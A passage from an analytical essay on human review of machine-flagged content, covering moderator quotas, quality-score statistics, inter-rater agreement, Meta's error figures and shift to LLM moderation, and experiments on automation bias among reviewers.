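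Chatterjee and colleagues propose simple fixes: rulebooks that open quickly, separate queues for each kind of violation, and the same number of steps for every action. The last seems especially promising because it would remove a reason for choosing the wrong action and wouldn't require lowering the quota.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of these habits are, and the study had no comparison group with lighter quotas. The screen-sharing partly makes up for these limits. People who know a researcher is watching have reason to be more careful than usual, so the reviewers probably didn't fake the shortcuts she saw.

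### When reviewers can't skip

Reviewers can take the easy items first only if the software lets them skip the others, and some systems don't. *Engineered precarities* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, draws on more than 35 expert interviews. One expert said that moderators could not skip any of their tickets, and another mentioned a limit of 50 seconds per task. DW's *Africa's content moderators want compensation for job trauma* quotes a former moderator who had to look at each item for at least 15 seconds.

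A minimum review time guarantees only that the item is on the screen. Claudia, one of the TikTok moderators in Colombia, had a phobia triggered by videos of people eating live animals, which were trending. She covered her screen and waited for ten seconds to pass, which the system's log would have shown as handling time.

Barrett also cites a Bloomberg News report from Austin, Texas, where many of Facebook's outsourced moderators reportedly tried to give their work as little attention as possible and listened to music or streamed films. People in both places seem to have been protecting themselves from the material or the workplace, and speed was not the obvious motive. A lower quota might not have made them look more closely.

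### How far to trust these accounts

Almost all of these figures come from workers' memories, because the documents that could confirm them are secret. Moderators commonly sign non-disclosure agreements. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), an investigation of a contractor's site in Arizona, uses false names to protect nearly everyone except two executives from retaliation. *Suicide attempts, sackings and a vow of silence* (Wilmot and Hall, 2025) reports that the roughly 150 moderators of Meta's content in Ghana said they were told not to tell anyone what they did, including their families.

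Secrecy could bias the evidence in either direction. Contented moderators have little reason to risk a penalty by talking to a journalist, and frightened ones may stay silent about something worse than anything published. Much of the available testimony comes from people who have left, often on bad terms. CPL dismissed Gray over his accuracy scores, and he sued CPL and Facebook. Zaicev was considering a suit when Barrett interviewed him. Facebook could have helped balance the sample by letting Barrett visit a site and talk to current moderators, but it refused his repeated requests.

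Some of the publishers have a stake as well. A union supported Gebrekidan's report while London moderators were trying to win recognition for the union, and Foxglove's page on Ghana asks readers to donate towards its investigation. Both could still be right about the quotas, and their stake is more reason to doubt how they characterize the work than the figures they give.

Some of these sources also share the same evidence. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023), the investors' class action against Teleperformance relies substantially on the Bureau's own investigation with *TIME* magazine, so the court filing adds little to the press reports. The IHRB article and Altiorem's summary both take the 7-to-12-second figure from Equidem's interviews, so it counts as one finding.

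*My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025) draws on a reporting team's conversations with around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. The reporter who wrote it had spent years on critical stories about the industry, yet she says many of these workers thought their targets were attainable. Others thought them unsustainable, and opinions varied a lot by company and team. Even among the nine Colombians, some usually got their bonus while one described it as impossible to attain.

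Companies have mostly not addressed the question of speed. In 2022, TikTok and Teleperformance sent the Bureau statements about wellbeing but did not respond to its detailed allegations. Teleperformance later told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that base pay in Ghana was more than double the minimum wage. Teleperformance's *Frequently Asked Questions* claims that its moderators are more satisfied than its other staff and leave much less often. That may well be true, but moderators who like the job, or need it badly, can still have too little time to do it well.

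Interviewers working separately in Ireland, Colombia, India and Britain found that reviewers in high-volume queues have tens of seconds per item, and that employers tie their pay or continued employment to both speed and accuracy. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* somewhat strengthens these findings, because its 38 interviews in India included contracting companies and local social media firms as well as moderators and unions. It also describes quality and quantity targets and decisions made within a few seconds.

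The evidence that quotas make decisions worse is weaker, and comes mainly from Zaicev and the study by Chatterjee and colleagues. Both give a believable mechanism, and it would be rather surprising if nobody cut corners under such quotas, but neither compares the accuracy of the same reviewers with and without a quota. The evidence for the particular shortcuts is weaker still, because the reports of skipped demotions and of yellow words each come from one moderator.

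### A wrong flag that a person confirmed

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photographs for a doctor. His phone automatically copied them to Google's servers. Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse material, and Google reported the father to the authorities. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) made the case public and identified him only as Mark.

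A comparison with known abuse images would have found nothing, since these photographs were new. In 2018, Google had developed a classifier to recognise abusive images that nobody had seen before. According to the article, a human moderator "would have reviewed" the flagged photos to confirm that they met the federal definition of abuse material. This describes Google's procedure rather than what a witness saw, so the reviewer's reasoning and the time spent on the photos remain unknown. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that both Google's system and its employees failed.

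The reviewer would have seen close-up pictures of a small child's genitals. In one, according to The New York Times, Mark's hand was visible, helping to show the swelling. The hand makes the picture look more medical to someone who knows about the infection, but probably less medical to someone who has just opened it from a queue of suspected abuse. The images didn't show that a doctor had asked for the photographs, diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics, which would have settled the matter.

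The reviewer would not have learned those facts by spending more time with the photographs, because what mattered was why the picture was taken, and the image didn't show that.

Two days after he took the photographs, Mark got a notification on his phone that Google had disabled his account for "harmful content". He requested a review and explained his son's infection. Google now had the missing context, but it kept his account closed. This is arguably more troubling than the first mistake, because a second review with better information is supposed to catch this kind of error.

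Google flagged similar photographs from Mark and a father in Houston, and reported both men without telling them. The police investigated and concluded that neither had committed a crime, but Google kept both accounts permanently closed, according to Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*.

Two cases are too few to show how often reviewers confirm wrong flags of this kind. Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled over 270,000 accounts as a result, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). An EFF technologist suggested that such accidents may be more common than the known cases indicate. The public learned of these two because the police cleared the fathers and a journalist told their story. If a parent lost an account and kept quiet out of embarrassment,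 no one would record it as an error.

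## What accuracy audits and agreement between reviewers show

Platforms check their reviewers mostly by having an auditor look again at some of their decisions, so what they call accuracy is usually agreement with another employee. Google would have counted the decision to confirm the flag on Mark's photographs as a mistake only if an auditor had been given that decision to check and had disagreed. An auditor who saw the same close-up, with the same context missing, might well have agreed with the reviewer.

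### How a quality score is made

A *quality score* is the share of a reviewer's sampled decisions that an auditor agrees with. At the Arizona site that Newton investigated, Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions every week. Another employee of the contractor reviewed the same posts, and Facebook staff checked some of those reviews. The target score was 95%.

Moderators can often dispute a mark against them. Disputes tend to raise scores, because moderators will object when an auditor wrongly marks a decision as a mistake but have no reason to report a mistake the auditor missed.

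A sample of 50 is small enough for luck to matter a lot. Take a moderator who is truly right 95% of the time. To meet a 95% target she needs at least 48 correct decisions out of 50, since 47 is only 94%. Her chance of making two mistakes or fewer is

0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.05² × 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.54,

where 1,225 is the number of ways to choose 2 items from 50. She therefore scores below 95% in about 46% of weeks, although her work hasn't changed. A moderator who is right 97% of the time still misses the target in about 19% of weeks, and one who is right only 90% of the time meets it in about 11%. Pooling ten weeks of audits would cut the typical error in the score from about three percentage points to one. That is little comfort to someone whose bonus depends on this month's score.

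Auditors make mistakes too. If a reviewer and an auditor are each right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only about 90.5% of items. The reviewer may then appear to miss an accuracy goal that she actually meets. Meta admits in *Precision* (2025), a page on how it audits its removals, that the people who label its samples sometimes get them wrong. It may therefore have two people judge a sampled post and a third break any tie. If each of the three is right 95% of the time, the final answer is right about 99.3% of the time, with an average of slightly more than two judgements per post. That estimate is optimistic because it also assumes unrelated mistakes, and a post that confuses one person will often confuse the next.

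### The score for approving everything

A quality score can be a bad guide to whether anyone is checking the flags, even with perfect auditors and huge samples. If 900 of 1,000 flags are right, a reviewer who approves all of them without looking scores 90%.

A more conscientious reviewer catches 30 of the wrong flags and mistakenly rejects 18 of the right ones. Her 882 correct approvals and 30 correct rejections make 912 correct decisions out of 1,000, a score of 91.2%, but 70 of her 952 approvals are wrong. She scores only 1.2 points higher than the reviewer who never looked. That difference is less than one extra correct decision in a sample of 50, so a weekly audit couldn't reliably distinguish between them.

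A third, more suspicious reviewer catches 70 of the wrong flags, at the price of rejecting 90 right ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Quality score | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90.0% | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) |
| Conscientious | 30 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 91.2% | 70 of 952 (7.4%) |
| Suspicious | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 88.0% | 30 of 840 (3.6%) |

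The suspicious reviewer has the lowest quality score but by far the fewest wrong approvals. Whether she is the best of the three depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A platform that mainly wants to avoid missed violations may not want someone who rejects 90 correct flags. If nobody can undo a wrong approval, she is probably the best hire, but a manager who ranks staff by quality score will put her last.

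In general,

quality score = precision × share of right flags approved + (1 − precision) × share of wrong flags rejected.

As the software's precision rises, the last term shrinks, and a reviewer's skill at catching wrong flags affects the score less. At 95% precision, a reviewer who approves every flag meets a 95% target, so rubber-stamping becomes harder to detect as the software improves.

When most flags are wrong, a reviewer can also score well by dismissing all of them. Among the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues ranked highest by hate score, only about one in 22 was hateful, so a reviewer who dismissed them all would have an accuracy of just over 95%.

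Auditors can solve this by measuring separately how often reviewers reject wrong flags. Our three reviewers score 0%, 30% and 70% on that measure. This takes more work, because auditors have to find the wrong flags first. At 95% precision, a random sample of 50 contains two or three wrong flags on average, and about 8% of such samples contain none. Auditors would have to judge about 1,000 items to collect 50 wrong flags.

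An employer could instead add flags it knows are wrong to the queue, such as those on posts that the platform restored after an appeal. These test items would have to look ordinary. They would also have to be rare, because people miss more of what they seldom see, and frequent tests would make reviewers look more accurate than they are. The tests would cover only the kinds of wrong flag that somebody had already noticed.

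### Error rates that platforms have published

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that its review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. Barrett multiplied this rate by the roughly three million items that Facebook's reviewers handled each day and got 300,000 mistakes a day. Zuckerberg didn't separate wrong removals from violations that reviewers left up.

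Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since published other kinds of figures. In May 2025 it announced that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States since January (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). By August, the reduction exceeded 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A platform can make fewer mistakes by removing less content. If it goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 250 removals with 25, it makes 75% fewer mistakes, but each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. Meta had set out in January to allow more speech, and Social Media Today objected that it was letting more violations through and presenting this as an improvement. Meta would presumably reply that, as it reported, violating content hadn't become noticeably more common in most categories.

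In December 2025, Meta published for the first time the proportion of its removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the figure at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% and 92%, respectively, at the end of the first half of 2026.

About one Facebook removal in eleven is therefore a mistake, close to the rate Zuckerberg admitted eight years ago. But he was writing about human review teams, and the newer figure also covers posts that software removed automatically, so the human reviewers' accuracy could be higher or lower than 91%. The figure also excludes violations that reviewers saw and left up.

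Meta adds that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is much lower than the share of removals that were mistakes because it counts all posts, and nearly all of them were never under suspicion. If people posted 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million.

Meta's estimates of prevalence (violations' share of what users see) also come from labelled samples, and they give some evidence of how much such figures depend on the people who do the labelling. In late 2025 the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training and new workflows for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. If that's right, measured precision could also shift just because reviewers label samples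 differently.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by language. The largest platforms must also report how many human reviewers they employ and what qualifications and languages those reviewers have, but the Act doesn't require an error rate for human reviewers.

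It does require platforms to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, but reversals are a poor substitute for an error rate. Between April and June 2020, when YouTube was relying more on software because of the pandemic, it removed about 11 million videos. Users appealed roughly 320,000 of those removals, the Financial Times reported that September, and YouTube reversed half of the removals appealed, or about 1.5% of all removals. The true error rate was probably somewhere between 1.5% and 50%, a range too wide to be much help.

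Some appeals also seem to go unanswered. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, most of them on Meta's platforms. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that the group could document a response in only 98 of the 296 cases with a known appeal. The group's cases aren't a random sample, and some of the removals may have been correct.

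### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

An average of 91% can include much worse results in one language. BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, found large differences between Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta commissioned the review, which BSR published in September 2022.

BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Meta's software also flagged Arabic posts as possible violations at a much higher rate than Hebrew posts. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its mistakes in Hebrew more often left violations up than removed acceptable posts. In one case, a contractor's employee put the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, on a block list after finding a similar name on an American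 list of terrorist organisations. BSR found several instances of unintentional bias but no intentional bias.

One cause BSR identified was that Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. An auditor who doesn't understand it either may agree with a wrong reading and give the reviewer a good quality score. BSR found the problem by comparing two languages and asking the people affected, and a weekly audit of 50 decisions would not have included either step.

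### Meta's claim that software makes fewer mistakes

Meta has meanwhile given much of the reviewing to large language models. In March 2026 it said it would cut back on outside contractors, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. Language models had by then, or soon afterwards, taken over about half of the requests that used to go to people, according to the Financial Times. Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. (heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* both summarise the newspaper's report, but only The Decoder dates the first half of the shift, to 2025.)

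The Financial Times' sources say the main purpose of Meta's new moderation systems is to save billions of dollars, while Meta says it is quality. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes a company statement claiming that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average while finding 10% more actual violations.

A 13% cut in errors is modest. If people get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the software gets 8.7 wrong. That could still be worth having at Meta's scale, but the figures are hard to interpret because they come from internal tests. Infobae notes that there is no description of what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered, and no independent check.

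The best clue is in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares its output with the decisions of its most experienced reviewers. This suggests that a mistake means a disagreement with an expert. That definition is sensible, and probably better than most, but it somewhat favours the software because Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers, including, according to heise, decisions in appeals. A model that has learned from the experts' past decisions will tend to agree with them even where they are wrong, whereas a contractor's moderator has learned mostly from the written policy.

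The time human reviewers had also matters. If quotas left them 20 seconds per post, the test shows that the software beats rushed reviewers. The same people might do better than the software with two minutes per post. Meta hasn't published that comparison.

An overall average can hide worse performance in some languages. Suppose four fifths of reviews are in languages where the software makes 25% fewer mistakes than people, and one fifth are in languages where it makes 35% more. If people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, the software makes 13% fewer mistakes overall. These numbers are invented, but they show that Meta's claim and its employees' complaints could both be true. Staff told The Guardian that the systems misread context, especially outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size, according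 to Harrison Dupré's summary, and users now find it harder to reach anyone who can correct a mistake.

Employees also told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the employees want to keep their jobs and Meta wants to cut costs. Meta reports much larger gains on particular tasks. In early tests on sexual solicitation, its systems found more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. With gains that large in some areas, the 13% average probably includes others where the software does little better than people, or worse.

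Software can also repeat one mistake across millions of posts before anyone notices, whereas a tired reviewer's mistakes affect only the items that person reviews. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025. The company has also begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violations, though it says people still validate the models' performance. If models took over the validation too, a low error rate might mean only that two models gave the same answers.

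### How often two reviewers agree

In May 2023 a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be hanged. Meta's systems flagged a news outlet's video of the speech 45 times. Two people then reviewed the video, and only one found that it violated the rule against incitement (Vargas Penagos, 2025, *Platforms on the hook?*). Policy experts agreed with the reviewer who had found no violation, and the Oversight Board upheld their decision.

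To find out how common such splits are, researchers have several people judge the same items independently. The simplest result is the share on which they agree, but two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. *Kappa* corrects for this. It is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means two reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of flags and agree on 85%. If their decisions were independent, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of flags and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Their kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

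Out of 200 flags, these two reviewers each reject 20, but they both reject the same flag only 5 times. When one rejects a flag, the other has approved it three times out of four. Their 85% agreement comes mostly from flags they both approved and had little reason to question.

When nearly all flags are right, a few disagreements can push kappa very low, and an estimate from a small sample will be unstable. If both reviewers approve everything, chance agreement is 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It's best to report kappa with the raw agreement and the approval rates.

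There is little direct evidence on how often moderators disagree. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, knew of only two studies that had tried to measure it, both of which had moderators judge comments from large Reddit forums. One study found disagreement on 23% of 222 comments, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for any number of reviewers) of 0.46. The other found disagreement on 13% of 134 comments, although *Venire* elsewhere gives this rate as 16%.

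The moderators with a kappa of 0.46 agreed on 77% of comments, fewer than our imaginary pair's 85%. Their kappa is higher than the pair's because they split their decisions more evenly between removing and keeping comments, so they would have agreed less often by chance. Comparing raw agreement across queues with different approval rates is therefore a mistake.

Both studies also compared the moderators' judgements with what had happened to the comments on Reddit, and found mismatches in 26% and 28% of cases. Moderators in the studies agreed with each other somewhat more often than with the live decisions. The people who made those decisions may have been more rushed, or known more about the conversation.

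These were volunteers enforcing their own communities' rules, and commercial moderators with written guidelines might agree more often. But the native speakers whom Tonneau and colleagues trained to label hateful tweets still agreed only moderately. Their agreement was highest for the most extreme hate speech, which suggests that overall agreement rates depend a lot on how many easy cases are in the sample.

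### Estimating mistakes without an answer key

If several people judge the same items, you can estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters), a system Facebook built to do this. CLARA estimates how common violations are, the probable true label of each item, and a *confusion matrix* for each reviewer. The matrix gives how often the reviewer approves or rejects right flags and how often they approve or reject wrong ones, which a single quality score doesn't show separately.

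Methods like this start with a guess at the true labels, perhaps from majority votes. They calculate how often each reviewer disagrees with the guess, then revise it by giving more weight to reviewers who seem reliable, and repeat these steps until the results stabilize. CLARA uses a statistical version that samples many plausible combinations of true labels and error rates, which also provides a confidence level for each item. It can treat a classifier's scores as coming from an additional reviewer.

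The confusion matrix makes it possible to work out how much an approval is worth. Return to the conscientious reviewer, who approves 98% of right flags and 70% of wrong ones. Before she looks, a flag has a 10% chance of being wrong. After she approves it, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 7.4%.

A second approval, from an equally good reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, lowers the chance that a flag is wrong to 5.4%, and a third lowers it to 3.9%, or about one in 26. A rejection by the first reviewer is far more informative, raising that chance from 10% to 62.5%.

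It therefore makes little sense to collect the same number of reviews for every item. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that collects another review only while its confidence is too low. At Facebook, it used up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting. The paper also reports that the system assessed reviewers' performance accurately and that its estimates of violation rates remained reliable when the quality of the reviewers changed.

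The main weakness of inferring the truth from patterns of agreement is that a unanimous mistake is treated as correct, so the method wouldn't detect that a whole team had misread a dialect. Nguyen and colleagues knew that mistakes cluster on difficult items, and were working on a version that accounts for difficulty. Meta has evidently been able since at least 2020 to measure how often its reviewers reject wrong flags, but its headline accuracy figure is still precision, which measures the accuracy of removals.

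### What a second opinion costs

Panel review, in which several people vote on an item and the majority wins, is the more familiar way to resolve disagreement between reviewers. If every item needed three votes, a team with 20 seconds of reviewer time per item would have less than seven seconds for each vote.

Venire, the system for which Koshy and colleagues named their paper, was designed to get most of the benefit of panel review with less work for moderators. A model learns from a Reddit community's moderation records how each moderator tends to decide. For each new case, it predicts every moderator's vote and recommends a panel if it predicts disagreement. In the stricter of two designs, the case stays in the queue until enough moderators have voted, and moderators can't see the other votes before casting their own.

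Koshy and colleagues tested the model in simulations. On a large public collection of comments labelled for toxicity, consistency was nearly the same when the model sent a third of cases to a panel as when all of them went to one. For a smaller but more realistic test, they paid crowdworkers to enforce an actual rule from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The model had to send 60% of those cases to a panel to get a similar result, but it still did much better than choosing cases at random and predicted controversy about as well as a human rater.

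With panels of three, sending a third of cases to a panel means about 1.7 judgements per item on average, and sending 60% means 2.2. Unless the employer hires more people, the 20 seconds for each judgement would shrink to 12 or 9. Nobody seems to have measured whether the added consistency is worth the lost review time.

Moderators who tried Venire liked the recommendations and said panels helped them take a more active part in the queue. Moderators interviewed beforehand expected Venire to be most useful for newcomers, who could see which cases were likely to be contentious before making an unpopular ruling.

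But Venire identifies cases where reviewers are likely to disagree, so it can miss mistakes they would all make. If every reviewer would have confirmed the flag on Mark's photographs, the model would have predicted a unanimous vote and sent the case to one person.

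## Experiments on people who judge machine-flagged items

Interviews and audits can't establish why a reviewer confirms a wrong flag. She may have had too little time, trusted the software too much, or seen a picture that would have misled anyone. Experiments can separate these causes, but few use working moderators. Most rely on students, members of the public or crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), who have less practice and much less at stake.

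### Explanations for crowd workers

Software can give a reason along with its flag. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reasons help people recognise toxic posts. Its 454 crowd workers all judged the same 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten that were subtly toxic and ten that only looked toxic. The researchers picked the 20 hard posts from those that a toxicity classifier had got wrong. One group of workers saw only the post. A second also saw the name of the group of people that the post might insult. A third saw a short explanation written by GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and a fourth saw one written by the researchers.

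The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, to 80.4%, and by more than seven points on the hard posts. GPT-3.5's explanations, which were right for 25 of the 30 posts, raised overall accuracy less, to 77.4%. It isn't clear whether they helped at all with subtly toxic posts, because the paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.4 points but the accuracy figures in the body imply none.

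Workers without explanations took a median of 10.6 seconds per post, and explanations added 4 to 5 seconds. Workers who saw only the name of the insulted group also took about 4 seconds longer, but were no more accurate. Of these workers, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. Seeing only the group's name apparently made people think harder without giving them useful information.

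A wrong explanation could make workers less accurate. GPT-3.5 described one of the subtly toxic posts as harmless, and 39.8% of the workers who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. This is a single post, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about wrong explanations in general.

An explanation such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate" also nearly gives away the answer, so the experiment partly measures how often people take advice, and many didn't take it. Even with a correct explanation for every post, workers misjudged 36% of the subtly toxic ones.

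Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had 240 crowd workers judge a toxicity model in bulk instead of flag by flag. Each looked at the model's predictions and chose keywords for which it seemed reliable. The system would then act on a comment only if it contained one of those keywords and the model predicted it was toxic.

These rules made the model more precise. When the model was trained on comments from the same community, combining it with keyword rules worked better than using either alone. A model trained on other data also improved, but keyword rules alone still did better. With the combined method, toxic comments that contain no keyword stay up. Lai and colleagues recommend the method for large numbers of low-stakes decisions, and think a person should decide each case when the stakes are high.

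They also mention a less formal test, in which they set up a version of their model to report toxic comments on a Reddit forum. The moderators asked them to shut it down because too many of the reports were wrong. Unlike these volunteers, a contractor's employee usually can't ask for a queue to be shut down because it wastes their time.

### Explanations for working moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 moderators at Snapchat, none of them new hires. Each one judged 2,400 short English posts, 800 in each of three formats. The formats were the post alone, the post with the policy rule it supposedly broke, and the post with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as "target" or "dehumanising comparison". The researchers varied the order of the formats between moderators.

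In every format, 10% of the posts were wrongly flagged, so precision was 90%. Another 10% were hateful but came with a wrong explanation. The researchers made these errors by hand and tried to avoid obvious ones, because moderators who noticed silly mistakes might have ignored the explanations altogether.

The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average when they saw the post alone. Highlighting saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while showing the policy rule saved no time. Experienced moderators already know the rules, and most said they looked at the rule only when in doubt. With highlighting, nine moderators became clearly faster, three became slower and 13 showed no clear change. All three who slowed down had seen the highlighted format first, when they were still getting used to the posts.

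Explanations didn't significantly change accuracy, even on wrong flags or on posts with wrong explanations. The 25 moderators each judged 80 wrong flags in each format, or about 2,000 decisions per format, so a five-point change would probably have shown up. The moderators showed nothing like the crowd workers' 16-point drop. One reason may be the moderators' experience. Another may be that their explanations only highlighted words, whereas GPT-3.5 gave the crowd workers a conclusion. The moderators also said they still had to read the whole post for context.

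Highlighting alone evidently doesn't make experienced moderators follow it blindly. The Indian moderator who deleted every yellow word was following her supervisor's order, while the Snapchat moderators had no such order.

The moderators' accuracy on posts without explanations ranged from 73.13% to 92.13%, and someone who confirmed every flag would have scored 90%, so the lack of change in accuracy doesn't mean that they were good at catching wrong flags. However, the answers counted as correct came from crowdsourced labels, and the professional moderators may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with those labels.

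The average of 18 seconds, measured by software, supports the pace of 15 to 20 seconds per item that moderators in India reported to interviewers. Among the experienced Snapchat moderators, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03, so a quota of 20 seconds per post would be easy for the fastest to meet but impossible for the slowest.

### What people miss without the machine

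The Snapchat moderators always knew they were looking at a flagged post. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews with and without flags at Anoki, a company that uses AI to generate video advertisements. The material is much milder than what moderators see, but the work is similar. Software compares each scene with the product's catalogue photos and flags likely errors, such as a suitcase wheel in the wrong place. A person then accepts or rejects each flag and can add problems the software missed.

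Five employees reviewed 120 ads with the flags visible. Two reviewers, one of them from the first round, then reviewed 60 of the same ads with the flags hidden. With flags, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Without them, the two reviewers averaged 26%. The reviewer who saw the ads both ways, two weeks apart, marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with flags and 19% without.

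Either people without flags missed more than half of the defects, or people with flags accepted many defects that weren't there. We can't tell which, because nobody established the right answers for these scenes. Agarwaal and colleagues did have independent labels for 120 scenes from other ads, made by people who hadn't seen the software's output. The software caught 26 of the 29 defective scenes but also flagged 30 of the 91 good ones, so only 46% of the scenes it flagged were defective. Reviewers in the main study accepted 75% of its findings about products, which at first looks like automation bias.

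However, precision rises with the share of scenes that are defective, and that share was probably higher in the main study's ads. The software flagged 70% of their scenes, compared with 47% of the independently labelled scenes. If its detection rate and false-alarm rate were the same in both sets, about 65% of the scenes in the main study were defective and about 84% of the flags were correct. In that case, the reviewers who accepted 75% of findings were slightly too sceptical, and people without flags missed most of the defects.

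But the 70% figure would also fit if the software flagged 60% of the good scenes in the main study, instead of a third. In that case, only about a third of the scenes were defective and 43% of the flags were right, so the reviewers accepted many wrong flags.

Other results make it unlikely that reviewers simply approved whatever the software flagged. The same reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags for mispronounced words. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on a product and 61% of those about its shape, colour or markings. A reviewer can check a mispronunciation by listening to one line, which is much easier than comparing a small detail on a moving object with a set of photographs. People may defer to software mainly when its findings are hard to check.

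There is also some evidence that people overlook defects nobody points out. In scenes that several people reviewed, 26 of the 29 product problems the software hadn't flagged had a mark from only one person, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. Reviewers could agree on a flagged problem because they saw the same defect or because they followed the same suggestion. The unflagged problems came with no suggestion, so for each of those 26, either the other reviewers missed a defect or one reviewer marked something that wasn't a defect.

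The software also missed things. In 60 of the 88 reviews where someone marked a problem in the script, the software had found nothing wrong with it. A queue of only flagged items would have left these scripts out.

The study covers only 20 products, and the company tested its own system on its own staff. The two reviewers who worked without flags barely agreed about which products were wrong (a kappa of 0.17). Their answers are therefore a poor standard for judging the other reviewers, though they are decent evidence that the unaided task is hard.

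### When wrong flags are rare

Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for an item miss it more often when it is rare. When most flags in a queue are correct, the rare item is the wrong flag, so the same effect would cause reviewers to miss a larger share of wrong flags as the software improves.

The comparison isn't perfect. Someone who searches X-ray images for a weapon and rarely finds one has reason to give up sooner, whereas a moderator working through a queue where most flags are correct usually finds the violation she is looking for. To recognise a wrong flag, she has to notice that there is nothing to find, or that what she found has an innocent meaning. Still, a moderator who has just confirmed 50 flags probably expects to confirm the next one, and may stop looking as soon as something roughly fits.

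Nobody seems to have tested whether moderators miss more wrong flags when wrong flags are rare. Calabrese and colleagues kept wrong flags at one in ten throughout, and Agarwaal and colleagues changed whether people could see the flags, not how many were wrong. The nearest evidence is a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This fits the idea that rare errors are easier to miss, but steady accuracy may make people less watchful for a different reason than rarity does.

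A direct test would be feasible. Suppose 25 moderators each judged 800 posts in a queue where 10% of the flags were wrong, and another 800 in a queue where 1% were wrong. They would make 2,000 decisions on wrong flags in the first queue and 200 in the second, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in how often they missed wrong flags. The wrong flags would have to be equally difficult in both queues. Otherwise, moderators might miss more of the rare ones because they were harder.

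### Speed and position in the session

None of these experiments gave moderators different deadlines and compared their accuracy, so none directly tests the claim that quotas make decisions worse.

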